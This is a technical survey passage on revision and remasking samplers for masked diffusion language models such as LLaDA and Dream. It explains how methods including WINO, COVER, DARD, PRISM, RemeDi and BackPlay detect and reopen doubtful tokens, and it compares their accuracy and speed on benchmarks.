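In this example with made-up numbers, a block of four positions follows the prompt "Anna has a market stall." An earlier step has written "She" and "sell", and the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.9.

| Before the step | Output of the network | Decision | After the step |
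|---|---|---|---|
| She | shadow probability of "She": 0.94 | above 0.9, keep | She |
| sell | shadow probability of "sell": 0.05 | below 0.9, remask | (mask) |
| (mask) | top token "fresh": 0.45 | below 0.6, wait | (mask) |
| (mask) | top token "apples": 0.70 | above 0.6, write | apples |

In the next pass, the network predicts the verb with "She" and "apples" as context, and "sells" is now the likely choice. In the same pass, it checks "apples" for the first time.

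The step wrote one token and removed another, so the block has as many masks as before. The sampler can also get stuck in a loop. If "apples" has a probability of 0.7 in every pass, and that is high enough to write the token but too low to keep it, the sampler will repeatedly write and remask it. New tokens nearby usually change the probability eventually, but Hong and colleagues' equations don't guarantee that the loop ends. An implementation can guarantee it by limiting how often each position may return to a mask, and by always writing the token with the highest confidence when none passes the threshold.

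The shadow output is also not exactly the leave-one-out probability. Each shadow mask attends to the other shadow masks, so the network receives every other written position in the block twice, once as a token and once as a mask. Hong and colleagues argue that the extra masks keep the network from being overconfident. Information about the token under test can also leak in indirectly, because neighbouring tokens attend to it in the first layer and the shadow mask attends to those neighbours in the second. WINO blocks only the direct route, so it allows this leak, which the hollow transformer prevents.

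### How much the check adds

Hong and colleagues tested WINO on the instruction-tuned LLaDA, with answers of 256 tokens in two blocks of 128. Their baseline commits one token per step and so takes 256 passes:

| Benchmark | Baseline accuracy (%) | WINO accuracy (%) | WINO passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.24 | 75.82 | 42 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 32.00 | 34.20 | 74 |
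| HumanEval (short programs) | 37.80 | 42.07 | 93 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 36.40 | 36.40 | 97 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 24.21 | 33.20 | 106 |
| Sudoku | 14.23 | 15.20 | 132 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 59.13 | 81.19 | 40 |
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 51.87 | 73.89 | 47 |

It is surprising that the faster method is also more accurate, by 22 points on the science questions. One likely reason is that the baseline does badly with long blocks. Two later papers re-ran WINO with shorter ones: Xiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop the Flip-Flop*, used blocks of 64, and Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Latent Roadmap*, used blocks of 32. The GSM8K results for 256-token answers line up as follows:

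| Block length | One token per step (%) | WINO (%) | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34.34 | 58.22 | Hong and colleagues |
| 128 | 73.24 | 75.82 | Hong and colleagues |
| 64 | 74.91 | 77.33 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 32 | 77.4 | 77.3 | Yao and colleagues |

The test set-ups differ somewhat between papers, but each row compares two samplers under the same conditions. WINO helps a lot when the block covers the whole answer. At block length 32, the usual choice for LLaDA, it does not improve accuracy, but it still cuts the passes from 256 to 54.

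At block length 128, the check clearly improves on threshold decoding. Hong and colleagues turned WINO into threshold decoding by switching the check off and raising the draft threshold to 0.9. Accuracy on GSM8K was then 72.33% in 81 passes. With the threshold at 0.6 and still no check, it was 70.28% in 35 passes. The full method reached 75.82% in 42 passes.

In one example comparing WINO with a baseline, the task is to find the total age of five siblings: three sisters aged 16, a brother aged 12, and another brother twice his age. The baseline wrote the answer, 96, before the steps that should have led to it. It then filled in those steps with the claim that the younger brother was also 24, which makes the sum 96. WINO first wrote 86, then remasked it and ended with the correct answer, 84.

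Counting passes overstates WINO's speed because the shadow block makes each pass slower. In Xiang and colleagues' GSM8K run, WINO needed 5.2 times fewer passes than the baseline but was only 3.0 times as fast. The added memory is small, at 2.4% in Hong and colleagues' own GSM8K test.

*Roll Out and Roll Back* (Zeng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses WINO to produce training data. If WINO remasks a token, the sampler probably wrote it too early, and the step at which the token becomes final is a better time to write it. The paper's extension, WINO+, runs WINO on many prompts and records the step at which each token becomes final. It then trains the model to predict tokens in that order, keeping later tokens masked until their turn. Ordinary training masks tokens at random, so it teaches no particular order.

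After this training, GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.82% to 76.58%, and the number of passes fell from 42 to about 37. The effect was larger for MMaDA, a model that handles both text and images. On Flickr30K, an image captioning benchmark, its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 53.83 to 63.38, and the number of passes fell from 25 to about 16. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than from the order of the tokens.

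### Saber and the flip-flop problem

Dong and colleagues' Saber (2025) tracks each committed token's probability from step to step and remasks tokens whose probability has dropped. It needs no shadow block. If the probabilities come from the ordinary output at visible positions, copying will inflate them, but a drop can still be informative. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with LLaDA, Saber raised GSM8K accuracy slightly, from 74.91% to 75.66%, in 120 passes. With Dream, it lowered accuracy from 75.82% to 71.04% and took 204 passes.

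Xiang and colleagues found that both Saber and WINO waste most of their remasking on flip-flops, in which the sampler remasks a token and later writes the same one back. They counted revisions in LLaDA's answers to HumanEval and MATH-500. The last column multiplies the other two:

| Method | Revisions per answer | Share that changed the token | Changes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saber | 64.5 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
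| WINO | 17.7 | 11.0% | 1.9 |
| COVER | 1.3 | 77.7% | 1.0 |

COVER, Xiang and colleagues' own method, does far less useless remasking than WINO. It also changes fewer tokens, so its advantage does not come from finding more errors.

Many of WINO's flip-flops result from its thresholds. WINO remasks a token with a shadow probability of 0.8 because it is below the 0.9 threshold. But no other token can have a probability above 0.2, so the same token will come back unless the context changes. The sampler then has to write it a second time. For one step, the network also has to predict the rest of the text without a word that was probably correct, which makes it less confident elsewhere and leaves fewer positions above the draft threshold.

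### COVER: hiding a token from itself only

COVER avoids this loss of context by hiding a token only from the prediction used to check it. In a transformer, each position stores a key and a value in every layer. Other positions compare their own queries with the key to determine how heavily to weight the value. COVER masks a small set of tokens to check. When any other position attends to one of these masks, it uses the key and value saved from the previous pass, when the token was still visible, so it gets the same information from that token as before.

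At its own position, a token under check must not use its saved key and value, or it could copy itself. COVER puts the mask's key and value back there, which changes one attention score and therefore the scale of all the attention weights for that position. If the position gave a share a of its attention to its own saved entry, and the swap changes that score by δ, COVER divides all the other weights by

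1 + a(e^δ − 1).

The weights then add up to 1 again, without a second attention calculation. Information can still leak through neighbouring tokens, as it does in WINO.

If the checked token is still the most likely one, COVER keeps it, even if its probability is only 0.4. If a different token is now the most likely and its probability exceeds the draft threshold, COVER overwrites the old one directly. Otherwise it remasks the position.

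COVER checks only tokens with a high value of

−log p · (1 + attention received from masked positions) / (1 + attention paid to newly written tokens),

where p is the current probability of the token. The score favours doubtful tokens that matter for the words still to come. It avoids tokens that attend strongly to what the sampler has just written, because their saved keys and values are likely to be out of date. If n tokens are visible and a share π of them score above the average, COVER checks about √(nπ) tokens. With 100 visible tokens and π = 0.36, it checks six. It never checks a token in two consecutive steps, and it stops checking a position after about five remaskings, which limits the loops that WINO's equations allow.

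On GSM8K with LLaDA, COVER and WINO have almost the same accuracy (77.26% and 77.33%) and need about 50 passes each. With Dream, however, WINO lowers accuracy from 75.82% to 74.00%, while COVER raises it to 78.92% in 52 passes. Saving the keys and values makes decoding much faster. When Xiang and colleagues masked the tokens for all positions instead, LLaDA needed 123 passes on GSM8K, and accuracy fell to 76.50%.

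Other gains are less certain. With LLaDA, COVER raises the HumanEval score from 39.63% to 40.24%, which is one more correct program out of 164. The largest speedup, 11.64 times for Dream on MBPP, comes from 512-token answers that COVER finishes in 36 passes. COVER stops as soon as it writes an end-of-text token, while the baseline always runs for 512 steps, so early stopping probably explains part of the speedup. The main comparison also leaves out threshold decoding.

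### DARD: keeping doubtful tokens out of the check

A check can also go wrong because the surrounding text contains errors. *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a city on the coast of Southern California. Both "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" fit, but a sampler that writes both words of the name at once may produce "Los Diego". Each word then fails the check because the other is visible, as with "She sell".

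Their method, DARD, gives each position one of three states. A position is masked if the network's confidence is below a lower threshold, trusted if it is above an upper one, and a candidate if it lies between them. A candidate holds a written token, but the network uses it with caution. DARD runs its checks with a shadow block, as WINO does, but with different rules for attention:

- The check on a trusted token uses only other trusted tokens.
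- The check on a candidate uses the trusted tokens and any candidates with higher confidence.

Suppose "Los" and "Diego" are candidates with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6. DARD checks "Los" without "Diego", and "Los" passes. It then checks "Diego" with "Los" visible, predicts "Angeles", and replaces "Diego" with "Angeles" if the new word's confidence is high enough. In an ordinary leave-one-out check, both words would fail because each is checked with the other visible.

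DARD is also careful about how candidates affect positions that are still masked. The network makes two predictions for each masked position, one with the candidates visible and one with masks in their place. DARD mixes the two, giving the prediction with candidates a weight of

w = (P + 0.1) / (P + D + 0.1).

P is the sum of contributions from nearby candidates that have just become trusted, and D is the sum from those just remasked. Each contribution halves with every eight positions of distance. With one newly trusted candidate eight positions away (0.5) and one remasked candidate one position away (0.92), w is about 0.4, so the prediction without candidates gets more weight.

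In an image caption that should read "A man in a black shirt is reading a book", the word "on" was a candidate after the verb. The network predicted "sits" for the verb with "on" visible and "is" without it. DARD had just remasked "on", so w was only 0.24 and the mixture of the two predictions gave "is". Such cases are rare. On GSM8K, w was at least 0.9 for 83% of predictions.

A confident error can still distort the checks on less confident tokens. In another caption, "football" and "field" were both wrong, and "field" had the higher confidence. DARD used "field" as evidence when it checked "football", so it trusted "football". It could not use the less confident "football" to check "field", and it remasked "field". One step later, "football" no longer had "field" to support it, and DARD remasked "football" too.

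Park and colleagues compared the methods at block length 128 and took the most accurate setting for each. Speed is in tokens per second:

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Speed | ARC-C (%) | Speed | Countdown (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saber | 74.7 | 30.5 | 72.2 | 69.0 | 28.9 | 24.7 |
| WINO | 77.8 | 30.6 | 78.9 | 25.4 | 31.8 | 12.1 |
| DARD | 77.2 | 34.5 | 79.6 | 36.4 | 34.5 | 15.5 |

DARD is faster than WINO on all three tasks and more accurate on two. Saber is much less accurate but is the fastest on two of the tasks, partly because it has no shadow block. One pass took 141 milliseconds with Saber, 184 with WINO and 187 with DARD, compared with 138 for an ordinary pass. The comparison slightly favors DARD, because Park and colleagues tried nine pairs of thresholds for it and only five settings for each of the others.

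The best evidence for ordering candidates by confidence is a test on MATH-500 in which only the attention rule for candidates changed. Accuracy was 34.6% when candidates attended only to more confident candidates, 32.0% when they attended only to those on their left, and 31.4% when they all attended to each other. Each rule took 58 or 59 passes. DARD still loses accuracy on long blocks, dropping to 22.4% on the same benchmark with a single block of 256 tokens.

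### Anchor tokens

Errors that clash, such as "Los" and "Diego", get low scores, but neighbouring errors can make each other look right. Yao and colleagues try to break up such groups by comparing doubtful tokens with reliable ones, which they call anchors. A token becomes an anchor if it passes the draft threshold and was also the network's top prediction for that position in the previous step. The sampler keeps the 12 to 20 most recent anchors and averages their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input.

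It uses this average, c, in two ways. At masked positions, it replaces the embedding of the mask with

(1 − γ) · mask embedding + γ · c,

where γ is at most 0.2 and is larger where the network is less certain. This gives the network a hint of the reliable part of the text before it predicts anything. For a newly written token that is not an anchor, with embedding e, the sampler removes from c the part that points in the same direction as e. It then adds a small multiple of the remainder to e. If this nudge changes the network's top prediction at that position, the sampler remasks the token.

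The nudge replaces the leave-one-out test with a stability test. The token remains visible and the network can copy it, so a token that survives may still be wrong. Yao and colleagues accept this and treat only a changed prediction as evidence. The sampler also tests each token only once, in the step after writing it, and never tests anchors, so it can't reopen a token that turns out to be wrong given text written much later.

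Requiring two matching predictions makes the anchors much more reliable. Yao and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 mark the errors in LLaDA's HumanEval programs. The share of anchors that lay in the marked passages was 43.5% when one prediction was enough to make an anchor, and 11.3% when two had to match. Requiring four matching predictions lowered the share only to 8.9% and left too few anchors, so accuracy fell from 48.8% to 45.1%.

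Unlike Xiang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues include a direct comparison with threshold decoding. It uses Dream, 512-token answers and blocks of 32. Each cell gives accuracy and the speedup over committing one token per step:

| Benchmark | One token per step | Threshold decoding at 0.9 | Threshold decoding at 0.6 | Anchor tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 56.1% | 52.4%, 3.0× | 42.7%, 5.7× | 56.7%, 5.5× |
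| MBPP | 56.2% | 57.0%, 4.9× | 48.8%, 7.7× | 57.2%, 7.2× |
| GSM8K | 80.2% | 80.0%, 4.9× | 74.8%, 6.5× | 81.1%, 6.8× |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 38.8%, 2.6× | 32.6%, 5.1× | 45.0%, 5.4× |

On MBPP and GSM8K, the anchor method is faster than threshold decoding at 0.9 but only slightly more accurate. On MATH-500, it is faster and 6.2 points more accurate.

It is less clear how much of this comes from remasking. On HumanEval with LLaDA and 256-token answers, the full method scores 41.5%. The paper reports two tests without the nudge, with scores of 40.3% and 37.2% for what appears to be the same setting. The hint at masked positions does not revise any tokens, and removing it gives 39.0%. The method also depends on short blocks. GSM8K accuracy with LLaDA falls from 79.5% at block length 32 to 70.8% at 128, below the 77.4% that LLaDA reaches with one token per step in blocks of 32. Yao and colleagues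 think that anchors are too sparse in long blocks to guide the text.

### Adding up scores over several steps

In *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the ordinary output at visible positions is as useless as the training loss suggests. They took captioned photographs, masked some of the tokens, and replaced some of the visible ones with wrong tokens. Lumina-DiMOO, a model for text and images, gave the wrong tokens clearly lower probabilities on average than the correct ones, without being trained to do so. Adding up the probabilities over several steps separated wrong tokens from correct ones better than using a single step.

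Their sampler therefore keeps a running total for each visible token, adds the logarithm of its current probability at every step, and remasks the tokens with the lowest totals. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so a token's total never rises while it stays visible, and the rule tends to reopen older tokens, which the network wrote with less context. The paper leaves unclear how much computation the scoring requires. Its text describes scoring tokens while they are visible, which needs no extra masking, but its algorithm uses the formula for leave-one-out probabilities, which would take a separate network pass for each token.

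They tested the method on GenEval, which measures whether generated pictures match prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. All the samplers used 64 steps:

| Sampler for Lumina-DiMOO | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| No revision | 0.86 |
| ReMDM | 0.87 |
| Remask the lowest scores from the current step | 0.86 |
| Remask the lowest running totals | 0.90 |
| Remask at random, favouring low running totals | 0.87 |

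A single reading of the visible positions brings no overall gain, so the improvement depends on adding up the scores. The improvement is largest for colours, where the score rises from 0.84 to 0.93. With 16 steps, the method does at least as well as the ordinary sampler does with 64. On MMaDA, which is much weaker at this task, the score rises from 0.49 to 0.52, compared with 0.51 for ReMDM.

The lead over ReMDM is also small when Lumina-DiMOO answers questions about pictures. On MMBench, the running totals raise accuracy from 58.7% to 60.7%, while ReMDM lowers it to 57.8%. On SEED-Bench, accuracy is 71.4% without revision, 74.2% with the running totals and 74.3% with ReMDM.

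## Training a model to spot its own wrong tokens

The checks described so far use networks trained only on correct visible tokens. Another approach is to show the network wrong tokens during training and teach it to recognise them. This takes extra training, but the network can then score every visible token in the same forward pass that predicts the masked ones.

### Critics for image generators

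Trained critics first appeared in image generation. *Improved Masked Image Generation with Token-Critic* (2022) adds a second network to a generator like MaskGIT. During training, the generator fills in the masked part of a real image, and the critic learns to output 1 for each real token and 0 for each generated one, as described in *Masked Generative Modeling with Enhanced Sampling Scheme* (2023). During sampling, the generator completes the image at every step, the critic scores all the tokens, and the sampler masks the least plausible ones.

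*Discrete Predictor-Corrector Diffusion Models for Image Synthesis* (Lezama, Salimans and colleagues, 2023) combined a trained scorer with corrector steps to reduce the errors that build up when a sampler writes many image tokens in parallel.

Both methods score a complete picture, so the generator first has to guess all the remaining masks at once. Early on, that guess is full of "She sell" errors, and the scores describe the guess instead of the half-finished picture. Scoring also takes a second forward pass. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises these objections and proposes PRISM, which scores a partly masked text without filling in the masks first.

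### How PRISM learns to score tokens

PRISM adds a small output module, or head, to an existing masked diffusion model. The head gives each visible token a quality score g between 0 and 1. Each training example takes four steps:

1. Take a text from the training data and mask a random number of its positions.
2. Run the denoiser, choose one masked position, and write a token drawn from the denoiser's distribution there.
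3. Label this token 1 if it matches the original token and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Show the network the text with the new token in place, and train the head to predict the label b by minimising −b log g − (1 − b) log(1 − g).

Suppose the original word after "She sells" is "apples" in 60% of the training texts and "pears" in the other 40%. When the denoiser draws "pears", it matches the original word, and so gets the label 1, 40% of the time. The head therefore learns the score 0.4. If the denoiser gives "pears" too high a probability and draws it 90% of the time, the head trains on more examples of "pears", but 40% of them still match. The denoiser's errors therefore don't change the score the head should learn. They would if the head were trained to copy the denoiser's own leave-one-out probabilities, which would also take a separate pass for each token.

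The general argument is short. Fix the text y that the head sees and the position i of the sampled token. Masking position i again recovers the text that the denoiser saw. Given that text, the original token and the sampled token are independent, because the denoiser had no access to the original. The label is therefore 1 with probability

q = p(original token at i is y_i | y with position i masked),

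which is the leave-one-out probability of y_i. The average loss for this text is

−q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g).

Its derivative, −q/g + (1 − q)/(1 − g), is zero only at g = q, so the loss is smallest when the score equals q.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof assumes unlimited data and a head flexible enough to reach the minimum. It also applies only to texts like those in training, where only the sampled token can be wrong. A generated text may contain several errors, and the proof doesn't cover the score of a token whose neighbours are also wrong.

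In practice, PRISM samples several tokens at once (4 for Sudoku, 8 with LLaDA and 32 on web text) to get more labels from each pass. The best score for a token is then its probability with the whole sampled group masked, averaged over the groups that could have produced the text. This can hide the errors that parallel decoding makes. In the "She sells / They sell" example, a perfect denoiser that fills both positions at once will sometimes write "She sell". When it does, the original was "They sell" half the time, so "sell" gets the label 1 half the time and the head learns to score it 0.5. The head learns the same score for "sells" in "She sells", so its scores don't distinguish the right phrase from the wrong one.

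The effect is milder in a long text, where most of the context stays original. Still, Kim and colleagues got higher MAUVE scores with smaller groups when they kept the total number of labels the same. They attribute this to large groups producing badly corrupted texts that rarely occur in real generation.

A token can also have a low leave-one-out probability because many words would fit in its place. To separate such tokens from wrong ones, Kim and colleagues trained a variant that predicts the full distribution at each visible position, and multiplied the token's probability by exp(H), where H is the entropy of that distribution. If 100 words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.01, exp(H) is 100, and the product is 1. If one other word has nearly all the probability, exp(H) is close to 1 and the product stays low. At 1,024 steps, the correction raised this variant's MAUVE score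 from 0.421 to 0.520. PRISM, which uses a single score for each token, reached 0.510 with half as much training.

### PRISM's cost and results

At each step, one pass gives both the predictions for masked positions and the quality scores. The sampler remasks the lowest-scoring tokens and writes new ones elsewhere. On web text, it starts remasking only halfway through generation, because early low scores often reflect missing context rather than errors.

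For web text, Kim and colleagues started from the 170-million-parameter model of Sahoo and colleagues and added a head of about 8 million parameters. They trained on 164 million tokens, about 1,600 times fewer than the original training used. The MAUVE scores were:

| Sampler | 64 steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| ReMDM, by recorded confidence | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
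| ReMDM, at random | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 |
| PRISM | 0.132 | 0.278 | 0.419 | 0.434 | 0.510 |

PRISM's lead is largest in short runs, where random remasking has few chances to hit a wrong token. The scores themselves probably contribute more to this lead than PRISM's extra training does. The first and third rows are Wang and colleagues' figures for the original network, but the second row comes from the network after the extra training and is hardly better than no remasking.

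The gains are smaller with LLaDA. Kim and colleagues trained about 250 million added parameters on 100,000 programming problems, which took 30 hours on 12 H100 graphics processors. With 512 steps, the HumanEval score rose from 34.1% to 39.0%, while ReMDM scored 34.8%. With 1,024 steps, PRISM and ReMDM scored almost the same, at 42.7% and 42.5%, and on MBPP ReMDM scored slightly higher, at 32.9% compared with 32.3% for PRISM.

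The head's target depends on the data, not the denoiser, so a trained head should also work for other models. To test this, Kim and colleagues used their PRISM-trained network to check tokens written by the unmodified LLaDA, and the HumanEval score rose from 23.2% to 34.1%. This set-up needs two 8-billion-parameter networks.

### NAVIRA: scoring and rewriting in separate passes

PRISM flags wrong tokens and predicts new ones in the same pass, so if its head flags "sell" in "She sell", the new predictions were still based on text containing "sell". *NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) scores the tokens in one pass, masks the doubtful ones, and then predicts new tokens in a second pass. It uses PRISM's head and trains nothing new, but each step takes two passes instead of one.

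It also chooses tokens to remask partly at random. A visible token with raw score s is chosen with probability proportional to exp(−s/τ), so a low τ concentrates remasking on the lowest-scoring tokens and a high τ spreads it more evenly. The best versions raise τ during the run. Fomenko and colleagues wanted to avoid repeatedly remasking the same positions, which can remove unusual but valid words.

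They compared the samplers at equal numbers of passes with the 170-million-parameter web-text model. Each cell gives generative perplexity, then entropy:

| Passes | PRISM | Separate passes | Separate passes and random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25.8, 5.17 | 12.2, 4.93 | 19.3, 5.20 |
| 256 | 15.9, 5.17 | 6.4, 4.49 | 12.9, 4.96 |
| 512 | 11.2, 4.97 | 3.1, 3.74 | 6.2, 4.19 |
| 1,024 | 7.6, 4.75 | 1.9, 2.91 | 2.7, 3.30 |

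The full method beats PRISM on both measures only at 128 passes. In longer runs, perplexity falls because the text becomes repetitive, as it did with heavy random remasking.

Fomenko and colleagues also had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, rate the texts from 1 to 10. At 256 passes, PRISM and separate passes alone both scored 3.29, PRISM with random choice scored 3.57, and the full method scored 3.68. Most of the improvement in these ratings therefore comes from the random choice, which adds no passes. All the ratings are low, as expected for texts written by such a small model.

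### RemeDi: one confidence score for every position

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built RemeDi from LLaDA in *Don't Settle Too Early*. LLaDA's sampler gives committed tokens a fixed confidence of 1, which RemeDi replaces with a learned score. RemeDi adds a second stream of four transformer layers that runs alongside LLaDA's 32 and exchanges information with them at four points. This stream gives every position a confidence score, masked or not, and brings the model to 8.9 billion parameters.

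At each step, the sampler ranks all positions by confidence and keeps the highest-ranked ones, whose number grows steadily. It writes tokens at any masked positions in this group and remasks any written tokens outside it.

Supervised training corrupts texts with both masks and random wrong tokens. At time t, it masks a share t of the tokens and replaces a share 0.4t(1 − t) of the rest. At t = 0.5, for example, half the tokens are masked, 5% are wrong and 45% are intact. The wrong tokens are always fewer than the masks, so a step that remasks all of them can still end with fewer masks than it started with. The confidence stream learns these targets:

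- 1 for an intact token
- 0 for a wrong token
- for a mask, the probability that the model currently gives the original token

Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own complete answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the choices that led to the better-scoring answers more likely. The probability of the choices at each step is the probability of the positions kept times the probability of the tokens written. The sampler draws positions one at a time, with probability proportional to exp(confidence), so that the probability of the positions kept is well defined. The reward is based on correctness in mathematics and the share of tests passed in programming. For open questions, it is a score from a model of human preferences.

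Supervised training raised LLaDA's scores from 78.3% to 86.3% on GSM8K and from 45.7% to 71.3% on HumanEval. Reinforcement learning raised them further, to 89.1% and 73.2%. Most of this is probably not due to remasking, because RemeDi also trained on about 19 million further examples. Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test with the same data and settings for both kinds of training:

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
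|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 34.7 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuning with remasking | 83.6 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 44.0 |

Remasking adds between 0.5 and 2.6 points here. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, it adds about one point over a similar method without it.

RemeDi remasks most often in programs, less in mathematics and least in general text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because code and formal derivations leave less freedom than open-ended answers. RemeDi also remasks more on harder problems. It remasks about 9 times per 32-token block on the easiest MATH-500 problems, of which it solves 86%, and about 14 times on the hardest, of which it solves 19%. Its token scores evidently respond to difficulty, but these counts include remaskings that bring the same token back.

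RemeDi sometimes remasks tokens to make room for other words. In one example, it remasked both tokens of "bounces" and wrote "again bounces" in their place.

### BackPlay: a head on a frozen model

PRISM and RemeDi change the generator while training the detector. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator untouched and trains only a detection head. For LLaDA, this head has three transformer layers and about 600 million parameters. It reads the output of LLaDA's second-to-last layer, so it needs no extra pass through the main network.

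The training examples imitate tokens that looked right early on. Training starts with a text that has 40% of its tokens masked, then masks more until 90% are hidden. The frozen model predicts the hidden tokens from the remaining 10%. Training then copies some of the model's most confident predictions into the 40% version, where the fuller context may show that they are wrong. The head learns to tell which visible tokens match the original.

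During generation, BackPlay checks the text every fourth step and remasks at most two tokens, only those with an estimated chance of error above 0.75. It also skips the last four positions it remasked, which limits switching back and forth between the same tokens.

Liu and colleagues compared BackPlay on GSM8K with two controls. One remasks random tokens, and the other uses a head trained on random wrong tokens. Each cell gives accuracy, with the average number of passes in brackets:

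| Tokens per step | No remasking | Random remasking | Head trained on random errors | BackPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% (160) | 75.8% (338) | 75.7% (158) | 76.7% (246) |
| 2 | 70.3% (78) | 72.0% (156) | 70.7% (79) | 74.3% (109) |
| 3 | 61.3% (52) | 66.6% (75) | 63.6% (53) | 70.8% (66) |
| 4 | 56.2% (40) | 63.1% (59) | 58.4% (41) | 67.5% (50) |

Random remasking looks useful within each row, but it takes more passes. With three tokens per step, it reaches 66.6% in 75 passes, while writing two tokens per step without revision reaches 70.3% in 78. BackPlay improves the trade-off between accuracy and passes, reaching 70.8% in 66. On MBPP, it scores 40.0% in 70 passes, about the same score as writing one token per step without revision, which takes 119 passes. These comparisons use a fixed number of tokens per step and leave out threshold decoding.

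Freezing the generator while training the head makes little difference. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model with remasking scored 63.5% on GSM8K when the generator was frozen and 62.6% when it was trained along with the head.

The source of the training errors matters more. The head trained on random errors needs almost the same number of passes as the sampler without remasking, so it rarely reopens a token. A made-up example shows why. Suppose the original word in some context is "figs" in 1% of texts, and training replaces 5% of all tokens. If the replacements are drawn at random from 100,000 tokens, almost every "figs" in this context is an original, and the head learns a score close to 1. But if the replacements come from the model, and the model with little context writes "figs" here 30% of the time, inserted copies appear in 1.5% of texts and originals in 0.95%. The head then learns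 a score of about 0.39, and in general it gives lower scores to words that the model writes too often.

PRISM's head would score "figs" at 0.01 in this context, because it learns only from sampled tokens and never from originals left in place. It flags any unlikely word, even if it is correct. RemeDi starts from random errors, but its reinforcement learning later exposes it to the model's own errors. Liu and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.75 for both heads, so the control may also do better with a lower one.

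### Reflective masking: the mask as a prediction

*Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains the denoiser to spot wrong tokens without a separate head. The denoiser learns to predict the mask token at wrong tokens, the same token at correct ones, and the original token at masks. During generation, the sampler remasks a token if the denoiser gives the mask a higher probability than that token. For text, the wrong tokens in training come from the 50 most likely predictions of a frozen copy of the denoiser.

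A remasked position looks the same as one that was never filled, so the model may write the same wrong token again. To prevent this, the method adds a trace of earlier tokens to the input at each position:

a_t = e_t + γ R a_(t−1).

The vector e_t represents the current token, γ gives older tokens less weight, and R is a fixed rotation that marks how long ago each one was there. The trace adds no trainable parameters.

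On Sudoku boards with 4 to 20 wrong digits, a model with 0.81 million parameters restored 82.4% of boards exactly without the trace and 93.4% with it. With the trace, the share of remasked errors that returned to the same wrong digit fell from 0.57% to 0.03%.

With LLaDA, accuracy on MATH-500 was 19.4% before training, 22.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.8% with reflective masking. On MBPP, the figures were 28.0%, 30.6% and 39.4%. Training took about five hours on two H100 processors. Part of the gain may come from the training rather than from revision. On ARC-Challenge, where the model answered multiple-choice questions without revising anything, reflective masking scored 86.1%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

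Some revisions do repair the reasoning. One task is to find a + b, where a < x < b is the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. The model first wrote −2 + 4 = 2 and gave 2 as the answer. It later remasked both numbers, wrote −1 + 5 = 4, and then changed the final answer to 4, which is correct.

### How often the detectors are right

Most of these papers judge their detectors by the final answers, but some results show more directly which tokens the detectors pick. Kim and colleagues found that PRISM's scores on web text closely matched leave-one-out probabilities from the denoiser. The head had learned its target, although a correct word can still get a low score.

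On HumanEval, PRISM corrected 19 of 26 syntax errors. It also broke a correct program by rewriting a sorting function so that it takes the maximum of an empty list. It missed a structural error in another program, which read musical symbols one character at a time although some have two characters.

BackPlay seems to remask many tokens unnecessarily. When it writes one token per step, each remasking adds one pass. On GSM8K, it used 86 more passes than the sampler without remasking, so it remasked roughly 86 tokens per answer if the answers stayed the same length. That is more than half of a typical answer, and the score rose by 1.3 points. One likely reason for the extra remasking is that the head learns to detect any difference from the original text, so it counts a different wording as an error even if it is just as good.

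In Sudoku, a model that overwrites correct digits can end up with a valid board that differs from the original. Without the trace of earlier tokens, 86.6% of the final boards in Zhang and colleagues' test were valid, but only 82.4% matched the original. With the trace, 93.6% were valid and 93.4% matched, so the model rarely replaced correct digits permanently.

Zhang and colleagues also measured precision in image editing, where the tokens to remask are the ones an instruction asks to change. With reflective masking, 99.7% of the changed pixels lay inside the target region, compared with 71.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The changes covered 73.0% of the region, compared with 48.4%. Finding errors in text is harder because no instruction describes what is wrong.

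## Overwriting a token versus returning it to a mask

Once a sampler has found a doubtful token, it can remask it, as most of the methods above do, or immediately overwrite it with another token. Overwriting is faster because the pass that identifies the doubtful token also supplies its replacement, while remasking needs at least one more pass to fill the position again. Overwriting also never leaves the position blank, so the other positions keep their context.

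The drawback of overwriting is that the network chooses the new token while the old one is still in its input. It may copy the old token, or choose another that fits the same misleading context. Remasking hides the old token, and the position can stay masked until the text around it has changed.

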